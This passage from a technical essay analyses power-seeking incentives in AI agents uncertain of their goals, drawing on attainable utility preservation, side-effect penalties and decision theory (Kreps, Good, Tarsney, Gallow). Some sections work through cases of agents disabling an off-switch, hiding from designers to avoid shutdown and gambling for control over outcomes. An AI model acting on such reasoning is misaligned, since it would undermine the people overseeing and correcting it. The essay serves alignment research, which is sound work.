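$$p>\frac{x-m}{P-x}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

The first fraction is what the agent loses on each step of waiting, divided by what it gains on each step after the message. For the robot it is 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. At γ = 0.99, waiting is better if p is above about 0.7%, which means an average wait of less than about 150 steps. At γ = 0.9, p has to be above about 7.4%, which means an average wait of less than about 13.5 steps. A patient agent will therefore accept a long period of low reward to keep options it may not use until much later. But if shutdown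 were worth more than 0.75 per step, waiting would be worse however high p was.

The same formula applies to the robot with two candidate goals that swap the values of the Workshop and the Garden. Without learning, it chose shutdown, worth 0.6 per step. With learning, it can wait in the Hall at 0.3 per step until it learns its goal, then go to the room worth 1. At γ = 0.9, it waits instead of shutting down if p is above 1/12, or about 8.3%.

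### Whether a later message makes the agent more careful

The agent's objective can also be written as the mean reward minus a penalty for lost ability. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the state the agent is in at step i, and let s<sub>i</sub><sup>∅</sup> be the state it would have been in by then if it had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. Turner and colleagues show that an agent waiting for the message can act as if its reward were

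$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\mathbb E\big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing},\gamma)\big]-\mathbb E\big[V^*_R(s_i,\gamma)\big]\Big)$$

again with the discount factor (1 − p)γ. The term in brackets is the ability to achieve the candidate goals that the agent has lost compared with the default. The weight on this loss, p/(1 − p), is the odds that the message arrives at the next step.

This weight, p/(1 − p), goes to 0 as p goes to 0 and grows without limit only as p approaches 1. Turner remarks in his thesis that it instead goes to infinity as p goes to 0, and infers that an agent becomes more conservative when it expects a later correction. The remark would be correct for (1 − p)/p, the odds against learning.

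The next table shows the weight for several values of p. Its last column gives POWER's share of the weight in the formula for w at γ = 0.99, and the mean reward makes up the rest.

| Chance p of learning per step | Penalty weight p/(1 − p) | Share of POWER at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 9% |

So an agent that expects to wait longer to learn its goal cares less about keeping its options open and more about its mean reward. This agrees with another comment in the thesis: as the expected time of correction goes to infinity, the agent can do no better than maximize the mean reward.

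### An agent that takes the sushi

An agent that keeps its options open for a later goal may get in the way of others. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They reasoned that breaking the vase matters because somebody may later want the agent to do something with the vase. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, which was to reach a randomly chosen state. This is close to a delayed specification game in which each candidate goal rewards a single state.

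They found that the extra reward can also give the agent a reason to interfere with events it did not cause. In one of their gridworlds (small grids of squares on which an agent moves), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's current task doesn't involve the sushi, but no future task can involve it once the human has eaten it. Agents trained with the exact extra reward took a longer route to move the sushi off the belt, on average once per episode, while agents without the extra reward left it alone.

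Krakovna and colleagues show this behaviour in an example with only two states. By default the agent moves from the first state to the second and can never return, but it can choose to stay in the first. Staying delays the agent by only one step if the future task turns out to be in the second state, whereas leaving makes a task in the first state impossible. The agent therefore stays unless it considers a task in the second state at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as one in the first, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99.

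To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary copy that followed the default policy from the start. The agent gets the extra reward for a future task only if the copy could complete it too, and only from the time when both would have finished. If the human would have eaten the sushi by default, the agent gets no extra reward for saving it. This change reduced interference per episode from 1 to 0 for agents that calculated the extra reward exactly, and from 0.64 to 0.05 for agents that estimated it with a neural network. For environments without chance events, they prove that no policy earns more of the extra reward than the default does.

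The formula with the penalty weight also includes the default policy, but subtracting what the agent could have achieved by doing nothing changes no choice, because that value is a fixed number at each step. An agent in the delayed specification game is still better off with more options than the default would have left it, and it would take the sushi if it might want it later. The designer imposes the filter that Krakovna and colleagues add, which does not follow from maximizing expected utility over candidate goals.

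### Penalizing gains as well as losses

Another way to restrain the agent is attainable utility preservation, the method whose unexplained success led Turner to study power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong goal. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, usually random ones. In the form used in the later paper, an agent that chooses action a in state s receives

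$$R_{\text{env}}(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

R<sub>env</sub> is the ordinary reward and N is the number of auxiliary goals. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did whatever was best for that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

The vertical bars, which take the absolute value, are the main difference from the delayed specification game. Gaining ability benefits the agent in that game, but here the agent is penalised for any change in ability, whether a gain or a loss. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli chose this form because of shutdown. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that hides from its designers keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty only for losses would not apply to hiding, but a penalty for all changes discourages it.

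This works only if the penalty accounts for delayed effects. In a gridworld called Correction, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. A version that compared each action with doing nothing for one step failed this test. After one idle step, the agent could still disable the switch, so disabling it immediately appeared to gain very little. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 for every step spent switched on, the penalty was 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would have made it 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiments' γ of 0.996. One remedy is to compare outcomes several steps later. Turner said on AXRP that the method makes agents accept shutdown in this kind of test at many penalty levels, but that he would not call a sufficiently capable agent of this type corrigible, meaning open to correction by people.

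Researchers still treat the size of the penalty as a practical problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### What the gridworld tests measured

Turner and colleagues used attainable utility preservation to test whether the delayed specification game captures what people mean by avoiding side effects. They chose two gridworlds in which the agent has 20 steps to reach a goal square. In Options, the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it. In Damage, the agent may bump into a human pacing back and forth. They compared an ordinary agent, which followed the best policy for reaching the goal, with an agent trained under the penalty. The penalty used 20 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.01.

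Each agent acted for 10 steps and then switched to the best policy for a "true" reward function it had not seen before. Its score was the discounted reward from the first 10 steps plus the most it could still obtain from the state it had reached. At γ = 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 250, so most of the score depends on what happens after the switch. The table shows how much higher or lower the penalized agent scored than the ordinary one.

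| True reward function | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random functions: share on which the penalized agent did better | 78% | 49% |
| The same functions: average difference | +15.59 | +1.22 |
| The same functions: median difference | +10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1 for the goal, −2 for the side effect | +472 | +495 |
| The exact opposite of that function | −2 | −20 |

The large differences in the fourth row are unsurprising, since Turner and colleagues designed the method to pass these cases. The last row is more informative because it shows that an agent whose true goal was to cause the side effect lost little by holding back for 10 steps, as it could still cause it afterwards. On random reward functions, the penalty helped clearly in Options but hardly at all in Damage, and Turner and colleagues did not know why.

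These experiments test a penalty for side effects and do not show that an agent waiting for its goal seeks power. Neither agent assigned probabilities to goals or expected the switch at step 10. The two gridworlds also contain no resources to collect or shutdown to avoid, so the agents could keep options open but had little opportunity to gain power over anyone.

Another test shows that these worlds do little to distinguish between versions of the penalty. Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the penalty, so that it penalizes an agent for gaining ability and rewards it for losing ability. The agent behaved exactly as before during the first 10 steps. In a world where an agent could gain more power, this penalty, the original one and the delayed specification game could lead to quite different behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived attainable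 utility preservation as a solution to the game, and that choosing between such versions of the penalty is still "more of an art than a science".

There is better evidence that an agent can preserve its options without knowing its candidate goals precisely. In the original experiments, five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect in Options. In larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, Turner reports that an agent with a single auxiliary goal obtained 98% of the usual reward with just over half the usual side effects. His explanation is that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, an agent could be badly wrong about what its goal might be and still keep much the same options open.

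### A message that is certain to come

The game assumes that the agent will learn its goal whatever it does, and that shutting down doesn't change when. Shutdown therefore only removes the agent's ability to act on the goal. Outside the game, an agent's behaviour may affect whether anyone can reach it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might use its power to prevent them from correcting it, or might go so far away that they no longer could. An agent that can affect what it learns needs a different model. On AXRP, Turner agreed that attainable utility preservation also assumes some ability to correct the agent, because an uncorrected agent will keep pursuing an imperfect goal.

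Doubt about whether the message will come at all can matter more than a long wait. Suppose the robot can shut down for a sure 0.6 per step, or carry on at 0.5 per step while it waits for the chance of 0.75. Suppose also that it is so patient that any finite delay is negligible, but it assigns only probability q to the message ever arriving. Carrying on is then worth 0.75q + 0.5(1 − q) per step, which is more than 0.6 only if q is above 0.4. Below that, the robot shuts down, and more patience would not change its choice.

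The message also has to be complete. If it only narrowed 100 independent candidate goals down to 25, the agent would still have to average over those 25 before choosing between shutdown and the three end states. Its average gain from staying on would be about 0.05, twice the gain with no message but only a fifth of the gain from learning its goal exactly.

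## Keeping options open for unknown future preferences

Long before anyone wrote about power-seeking in AI, economists studied the similar problem of how to choose now without knowing what one will want later. The analysis of the delayed specification game starts with an agent's credence in several goals and explains why the agent would keep its options open. Part of the economic theory instead starts with an agent that likes to keep its options open and works out what the agent could be uncertain about.

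*On Flexibility of Future Preference*, by the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1962; published in a book in 1964), was an early attempt at a theory of keeping options open for unknown future preferences. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans describes it as an attempt to formalize a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. In a discussion at the same meeting, he gave the example of a planner who builds equipment suited to many kinds of production, although more specialized equipment would be cheaper if the planner already knew what to produce. He thought the idea mattered in practice but was hard to formalize, and said his own efforts "did not carry very far".

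### Kreps's theorem

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) splits the choice into two stages. The agent first chooses a menu (a set of items) and later chooses one item from it. The theorem covers only the choice of menu. For the robot in the earlier examples, the items could be rooms, and the menus could be the Workshop alone, the Garden alone, or both.

For a finite number of items, the theorem needs three axioms:

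1. The agent can compare any two menus, and its comparisons are consistent: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
3. If adding some items to a menu makes it no better, then adding the same items to a larger menu that contains the first makes that one no better either.

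An agent certain of its goal satisfies all three of Kreps's conditions. It also satisfies a stronger one, that two menus combined are exactly as good as the better of the two, because it already knows which item it will pick. Kreps does not require this, so an agent that meets his conditions may strictly prefer the combined menu to either menu alone.

The theorem states that an agent satisfies the three axioms if and only if its ranking of menus matches the ranking given by

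$$V(A)=\sum_{s}p(s)\max_{x\in A}u(x,s)$$

for some finite list of possible future tastes s, with probabilities p(s) and utilities u(x, s). The agent behaves as though it will learn its taste and then choose the best item for it. Like POWER, V(A) is an expected maximum, with the maximum taken separately for each taste.

Suppose the robot prefers having both rooms to having only the Workshop, and prefers having only the Workshop to having only the Garden. No single taste produces this ranking, because with one taste the better room would be worth as much as both together. Two possible tastes are enough to produce it if, for example, the robot wants the Workshop with probability 0.6 and the Garden with probability 0.4, and values the room it wants at 1 and the other at 0. The Workshop alone is then worth 0.6, the Garden alone 0.4, and both together 1.

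One direction of the proof is easy. Adding items to a menu can't lower the maximum for any taste, which gives the second axiom. If adding some items doesn't raise V, it doesn't raise the maximum for any taste with positive probability. Adding the same items to a larger menu that contains the first can't raise those maximums either, which gives the third axiom.

The other direction requires a list of tastes that reproduces the agent's ranking. One way to build it is as follows:

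- Take each menu and add every item that makes it no better. Call the result a closed menu. By the third axiom, adding all these items together also makes the menu no better.
- For each closed menu, invent a taste that gives 0 to every item inside it and the same positive number to every item outside it. A menu misses out on this number exactly when the closed menu contains all its items.
- Choose the numbers in order, from the best closed menus to the worst, so that equally ranked menus miss out on the same total and lower-ranked menus miss out on more. This is always possible, because any closed menu that contains a given menu is strictly better than it, except for the one built from that menu in the first step.

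In the robot example, the Workshop alone is a closed menu because adding the Garden improves it, and its taste values only the Garden. The Garden alone is also a closed menu, and its taste values only the Workshop. The Workshop ranks higher, so it must miss out on less than the Garden does. This holds if the Workshop misses out on 0.4 and the Garden on 0.6. The third closed menu contains both rooms, so its taste values neither, and we can ignore it.

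### What an agent's choice of menus reveals

By this half of the theorem, an agent that prefers larger menus in the way the axioms describe acts as if it were unsure of its future preferences, but it may be certain of its goal and unsure only about the world. For example, a robot that only wants to repair a machine might want access to both rooms because it doesn't know which one contains the machine, and it could rank the menus in exactly the same way as an agent unsure of its future preferences.

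Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, interprets a preference for flexibility as implicit uncertainty, reflecting that the agent expects contingencies it cannot foresee. An agent could therefore keep options open because it expects to develop preferences it cannot predict, even if it cannot list any candidate goals.

Even if the uncertainty is about goals, the ranking of menus doesn't determine the agent's credences. In the robot example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same menu values if the Workshop is worth 1.2 under the first taste and the Garden 0.8 under the second, because only the product of probability and utility matters. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) allow menus of lotteries. The agent's choices then determine an essentially unique set of possible future preferences,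 but they still don't separate the probabilities from the utilities.

*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, by Ahn and Sarver, separates them by also using the agent's later choices. If the robot correctly anticipates its own behaviour and chooses the Garden 40% of the time when it has both rooms, the probability of the second taste is 0.4. Both rooms must then have the same value when the robot wants them. Ahn and Sarver also describe agents that entirely overlook some of their later tastes. Such an agent would do too little to keep its options open.

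*Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) lets the agent's beliefs about its taste depend on an observable event, while the utilities under each taste stay fixed. Suppose that the products of probability and utility are 0.6 for the Workshop and 0.4 for the Garden in dry weather, and 0.3 and 0.8 in wet weather. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1 in each kind of weather, the Workshop must be worth 0.9 to a robot that wants it, and the Garden 1.2 to a robot that wants it. The probability of wanting the Workshop is then 2/3 in dry weather and 1/3 in wet weather.

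Some agents violate the second axiom because they prefer fewer options. Suppose the robot is certain that it wants the Workshop, but expects somebody to change its goal to the Garden later. It would want the Garden door locked now. Dekel and colleagues allow for such preferences for commitment. An agent that fits Kreps's theorem wants its later choice to follow its preference at that time, whereas this robot regards the later preference as a mistake to guard against. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* includes both keeping one's options open and preserving one's final goal among the proposed convergent instrumental goals. The two conflict here, and the robot's choice between them depends on whether it expects to discover its goal or to have a different one imposed on it.

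### An irreversible choice

Environmental economists developed a related idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974). Quasi-option value arises only when there is uncertainty, an action is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

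Suppose an agent can clear an old wood now, clear it in a second period, or leave it standing. It gives a credence of 0.6 to a goal under which having the land clear in the second period is worth 10, and a credence of 0.4 to a goal under which it is worth −10. Clearing the wood now also brings an immediate benefit of 2 under either goal. Leaving the wood standing is worth 0.

| Choice now | The agent never learns its goal | The agent learns its goal before the second period |
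|---|---|---|
| Clear the wood | 2 + 6 − 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 |

If the agent waits but never learns its goal, it clears the wood in the second period, for an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. If it learns its goal, it clears the wood only under the first goal, and waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The prospect of learning therefore changes the best choice from clearing to waiting, although the agent's credences and utilities are the same in both cases.

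This follows a model from *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), which defines quasi-option value as the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, here 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that ignored the possibility of learning could still choose correctly if it treated this amount as a tax on clearing the wood now. It would then compare 4 − 4 = 0 for clearing with 2 for waiting, and wait.

Quasi-option value can never be negative, but waiting can still be a mistake. If clearing the wood now brought an immediate benefit of 5 instead of 2, clearing would be worth 7 in total and waiting would still be worth 6. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that one should always avoid irreversible acts. Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, and the agent still has to weigh the remaining benefit against the costs.

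Fisher and Hanemann also consider cases where the agent can learn only by acting, such as an oil company that may have to drill to find out whether a field contains enough oil. If clearing 1% of the wood were the only way for the agent to learn its goal, it could clear that much now and decide on the rest later. This would be worth 0.02 + 6 − 0.04 = 5.98, far more than clearing everything at once. Learning by acting is therefore a reason for some irreversible change, but only a small one in this case. They think that people can usually settle the main uncertainty about wild land by separate research, such as studying the medicinal properties of its plants.

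*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies similar reasoning directly to uncertainty about future preferences. It finds that the resulting option values can give strong reasons for conservation, and that under some conditions they have the same effect as discounting future benefits less.

### Good's theorem

The agent that waits gains 4 from learning its goal, while the agent that has already cleared the wood gains nothing, because it no longer has a choice. Neither loses by learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that has yet to choose. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that several others proved similar results, beginning with Hosiasson in 1931.

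Let the agent choose an action f from a finite set, either now or after learning which one of several possible pieces of evidence E is true. Then

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb E[u(f)\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_f \mathbb E[u(f)]$$

The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The inequality holds because an agent that learns first could still ignore the evidence and take the action that looked best beforehand. Its expected utility, averaged over the possible pieces of evidence, would then equal the right side. Choosing the best action for each piece of evidence does at least as well.

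The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will continue to do so.
- It is certain that it will update its credences by conditionalization, which means replacing its old credence in each claim with its credence in that claim given the evidence.
- Exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true, and the agent learns which.
- Learning costs nothing and changes neither the available actions nor the utilities.

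Agents that violate these assumptions may rationally refuse free information. The last assumption also excludes messages that change the agent's goal instead of revealing it.

Incomplete information can still be useful. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that it wants the Workshop and 0.4 that it wants the Garden, and the right room is worth 1. Without more evidence it chooses the Workshop, for an expected utility of 0.6. A clue that points to the right room three times out of four raises this to 0.75, because the robot should now follow the clue. If the clue is right only 55% of the time, the robot should choose the Workshop whatever the clue indicates, so the clue has no value, as with any information that could not change what the agent does.

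### When an extra option is worth its price

Good's theorem says that learning is never worse for a given set of actions, but an agent seeking power usually has to pay to enlarge that set. By Kreps's formula, adding an item x to a menu A is worth

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max\Big(0,\;u(x,s)-\max_{a\in A}u(a,s)\Big)$$

A new item adds value only under goals for which it is better than everything the agent already has, and the gain is its utility minus that of the best existing item. The item's expected value is the sum of these gains, each weighted by the probability of the goal. If the agent must give up expected utility to get the item before learning its goal, it should do so only if it gives up less than this sum.

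For an agent with many options, the sum can be very small. Suppose the agent will learn its goal, and that for each option its credence over rewards is uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the other options. With k options it expects k/(k + 1), so one more option adds

$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}-\frac{k}{k+1}=\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

A fourth option is worth 0.05, and a tenth about 0.009. If each option also subtracts 0.01 from the agent's utility, the agent stops at nine. If it had only a 50% chance of ever learning its goal, each extra option would be worth half as much and it would stop at six. If it were certain it would never learn its goal, an extra option would be worth nothing.

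Resources that improve the outcome under every candidate goal do not necessarily lose value so quickly. For the office-supplies robot split between paperclips and staples, doubling its output is worth 50 if it never learns which goal is right, but 90 if it will learn before making anything. At a price of 60, it should buy the extra capacity only if it expects to learn. It should also refuse if the extra machine would break down before it learned which goal is right, because the machine would then run only while the robot still had to divide its output between the two goals.

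An option can also be less valuable to an agent that expects to learn its goal. Suppose the robot that is unsure between the Workshop and the Garden could add a third room worth 0.8 under both goals. If it will never learn its goal, this room raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8. If it will learn, it can get 1 from the two rooms it already has, so the third adds nothing. Expecting to learn therefore favours options that are excellent for one goal over options that are acceptable for all.

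This matters for the claim that an agent expecting to learn will avoid irreversible acts. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the claim holds if a more flexible position makes information worth more to the agent. The wood meets this condition, since learning there is worth 4 to an agent that has waited and nothing to one that has not. The third room does not, because it lowers the value of learning from 0.4 to 0.2. The paper also finds that the claim fails for agents that are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

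When the claim holds, it applies to the agent's own acts as well as to what others do to it. Permanent shutdown removes every later choice, but a pause that ends before the agent learns its goal removes none, so the agent loses only what it would have gained in the meantime. Clearing the wood to make room for more computers may also remove something the agent would later want. If clearing it removed one of four options and added only one new one, with rewards drawn as before, the agent would have no reason to give anything up to do it.

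Destroying the off-switch to resist shutdown also removes an option. If the switch is the agent's only way to turn itself off, and shutdown is one of four end states with rewards drawn as before, destroying the switch leaves the agent only three to choose from. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.05 in expected reward for a way of staying on that left the switch intact.

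## A randomly drawn goal compared with an unknown goal

Most of the calculations so far assumed that, under the agent's credence, rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, relies on much weaker assumptions. Tarsney asks what an observer can predict about an agent whose goal is drawn at random. His definitions also apply to an agent that has one goal but doesn't know which. If this agent expects to learn its goal, it wants power more consistently than agents with randomly drawn goals do, though not always more strongly.

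### Lotteries and random agents

Tarsney models a series of choices as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, and the agent's utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot at the Dock, this agent collects no rewards along the way.

A strategy for the tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. The agent's options at any point in the tree are the lotteries it can still bring about from there. The agent may also choose randomly between strategies, so any mixture of two available lotteries is available too.

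A "random agent" maximizes expected utility, and its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- Regularity: every region of possible utility functions that has some volume also has some probability.
- Non-uniformity: utility functions that rate all outcomes equally have probability zero.

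If two options tie, the random agent chooses between them at random.

Tarsney then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of positions in decision trees is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

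### Four ways to have more power

For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes this precise in four ways.

Inclusion is the simplest way to compare the power that two positions give. Position A gives more power than position B if A offers every lottery that B offers and at least one more. No agent can do worse in A than in B. For each extra lottery, there are some utility functions under which it beats everything in B, and regularity gives these functions a positive probability. Agents with these functions choose A, and the rest are at least as likely to choose A as B. Inclusion is therefore strictly convergent.

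Interiority means that one set of options, A, offers every lottery in another set, B, and every lottery that differs only slightly from one of them. Any agent without a flat utility function prefers A, because it can take its favourite lottery in B and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Interiority is therefore absolutely convergent.

Real options rarely include one another so neatly, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes. This gives two broader relations, permuted inclusion and permuted interiority. Permuted interiority is strictly convergent. It is not absolutely convergent, because A's lotteries may favour outcomes that a particular agent dislikes. Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent, as Tarsney shows with a choice between going up and going down:

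| Available lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, option A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, option B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers option A, which is the lottery for going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. It also offers option B, so going down gives more power. But a random agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and these preferences are equally likely, so it is as likely to go up as down. Option B doesn't change this, because it benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

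### The same distribution as one agent's credence

Now take a single agent that holds such a distribution as its credence about its own utility function. Suppose it will learn its goal after choosing between two positions but before making any later choice, whichever position it picks. This agent, the learner, values a position t at

$$W(t)=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal C}\Big[\max_{\ell\in L(t)}u(\ell)\Big]$$

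where 𝒞 is its credence, L(t) is the set of lotteries available from t, and u(ℓ) is the expected utility of lottery ℓ. Kreps's theorem involves the same kind of expected maximum.

The learner strictly prefers A to B whenever A offers more lotteries by inclusion, with or without relabelling:

1. Relabel the outcomes so that A offers everything B offers. This doesn't change the value of B to the learner, because its credence is symmetric.
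2. Under every candidate goal, A's best lottery is now at least as good as B's, since A offers all of B's lotteries.
3. A also offers a lottery that the relabelled B lacks. Under some utility functions this lottery beats everything in B, and regularity gives these functions positive credence. The average for A is therefore strictly higher.

In the choice between up and down, let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of outcomes 1 and 2. If outcome 1 is better, going down loses (u₁ − u₂)/6. If outcome 2 is better, going down gains (u₂ − u₁)/3. When utilities are independent and uniform, the average of u₂ − u₁, counted as zero whenever it is negative, is 1/6, and the same holds for u₁ − u₂. So

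$$W(\text{down})-W(\text{up})=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac16-\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac1{36}$$

The learner always goes down, while random agents split evenly. Counting the random agents doesn't reflect that going down gains twice as much when it is right as it loses when it is wrong.

But 1/36 is only about 0.028. If going down carries a penalty of 0.02 under every goal, the learner still goes down, and so do about 44% of random agents. If the penalty is 0.03, the learner goes up, although about 41% of random agents still go down.

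| Power relation | Random agents | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | More than half choose A | Chooses A |
| Interiority | All choose A | Chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | At least half choose A | Chooses A |
| Permuted interiority | More than half choose A | Chooses A |

An agent that has the same symmetric credence but will never learn its goal is still indifferent between all positions, even between having no power and having complete control.

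### Positions that power does not rank

None of the four relations ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent. His proof for three outcomes compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the other, it can pick any one outcome and get it with probability 3/5, and each of the other two with probability 1/5.

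The better position depends on how demanding the agent is. An easily pleased agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and all others 1, while a demanding agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and all others 0.

| Type of agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 0.8 |
| Demanding | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The distribution of utility functions can concentrate arbitrarily closely around either type and still meet Tarsney's three conditions. So an observer who knows only that the conditions hold cannot tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

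The learner can always rank the two, because W assigns a number to every position, but the ranking depends on its credence. Suppose it has credence q that it is easily pleased and 1 − q that it is demanding, and has no idea which outcome is exceptional. Ruling out an outcome is then worth 0.5 + 0.5q and favouring one is worth 0.6 + 0.2q, so the learner prefers to rule one out if q is above 1/3.

At q = 0.4, the learner disagrees with most of the random agents. Sixty per cent of them are demanding and would favour an outcome. The learner would rule one out, because doing so gains 0.2 if the learner is easily pleased and loses only 0.1 if it is demanding. An observer who expected the learner to act like the majority would therefore be wrong.

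Tarsney also considers measuring an agent's power as the highest probability with which it can end up in a given set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. This equals W for a learner that thinks its goal is to end up in one of these sets, with equal credence in each. A measure of power that looks neutral can therefore be equivalent to assuming a particular distribution of credence over goals.

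### Gambling for absolute power

Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximizes expected utility, this position is at least as good as any other. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. An agent might still not seek such power if it already expected to do very well, or if seeking it required large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks convergence might predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents where none could come close to absolute power.

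He leaves it to later research to determine how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad. We can calculate this for independent, uniform utilities. Suppose there are 99 possible outcomes. If the agent does nothing, it gets one particular outcome. If it tries to take control, it can choose any of the 99 if it succeeds, but failure is worth 0 under every goal.

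An agent that is still learning its goal expects a utility of 0.5 from doing nothing and 0.99 from gaining control, so it tries to gain control whenever the risk of failure is below about 49.5%. An agent with a randomly drawn goal already knows how much it likes the outcome it would get by doing nothing.

| Risk of failure | Random agents that try | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | Tries |
| 40% | 59% | Tries |
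| 60% | 40% | Declines |

At a 10% risk, about one in nine agents with randomly drawn goals is content enough to leave things alone. The learner may have the same goal as one of these agents, but it has to decide before it can find out.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random, but he finds much less convergence. He represents desires as a number for each way the world could turn out. The numbers are drawn independently from distributions that have the same mean and are symmetric around it.

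Gallow also includes the agent's act in the description of the world, so two different acts never lead to the same world. The agent can therefore care about the act itself. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting its calculations to seize resources. In Tarsney's proofs, by contrast, different acts can lead to the same outcome, and the agent cares only about the outcome.

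For a single choice between two acts, Gallow proves that randomly sampled desires are equally likely to favour either. With more than two acts, the odds can differ, but each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best. With four acts, each has at least a 12.5% chance, including any that gives up power. However, he also finds three biases.

One bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. Gallow proves this for desires that follow a bell curve. Suppose an agent has three options. Two have certain results, and the third is a fair coin toss between two other results. The value of the coin toss is the average of its two results, so it is less likely to be very good or very bad. It is the best option about 30% of the time, while each certain act is best about 35% of the time. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance, and suggests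 that improving one's own intelligence may leave more to chance.

An agent that had to choose among these three acts before learning its goal would be indifferent. Chance would matter to it only in the options it had after learning the goal. If σ is the standard deviation of the desires, a later choice between two certain results has an expected value 0.56σ above the mean, compared with only 0.40σ for a later choice between two separate coin tosses. An agent that will learn its goal therefore wants its later options to be reliable as well as numerous.

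Another bias is toward having more choices later. In Gallow's example, the agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five equally promising prizes, an agent with a randomly drawn goal waits on the first day unless that day's prize is its favourite, so it waits 80% of the time. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal but will learn it overnight always waits. If the prizes' utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this agent expects 0.8 from waiting and choosing among the other four, compared with 0.5 from taking the first.

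Gallow emphasizes that this is not a bias toward survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the agent's desires are sampled from a bell curve and it picks a complete plan in advance, it will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

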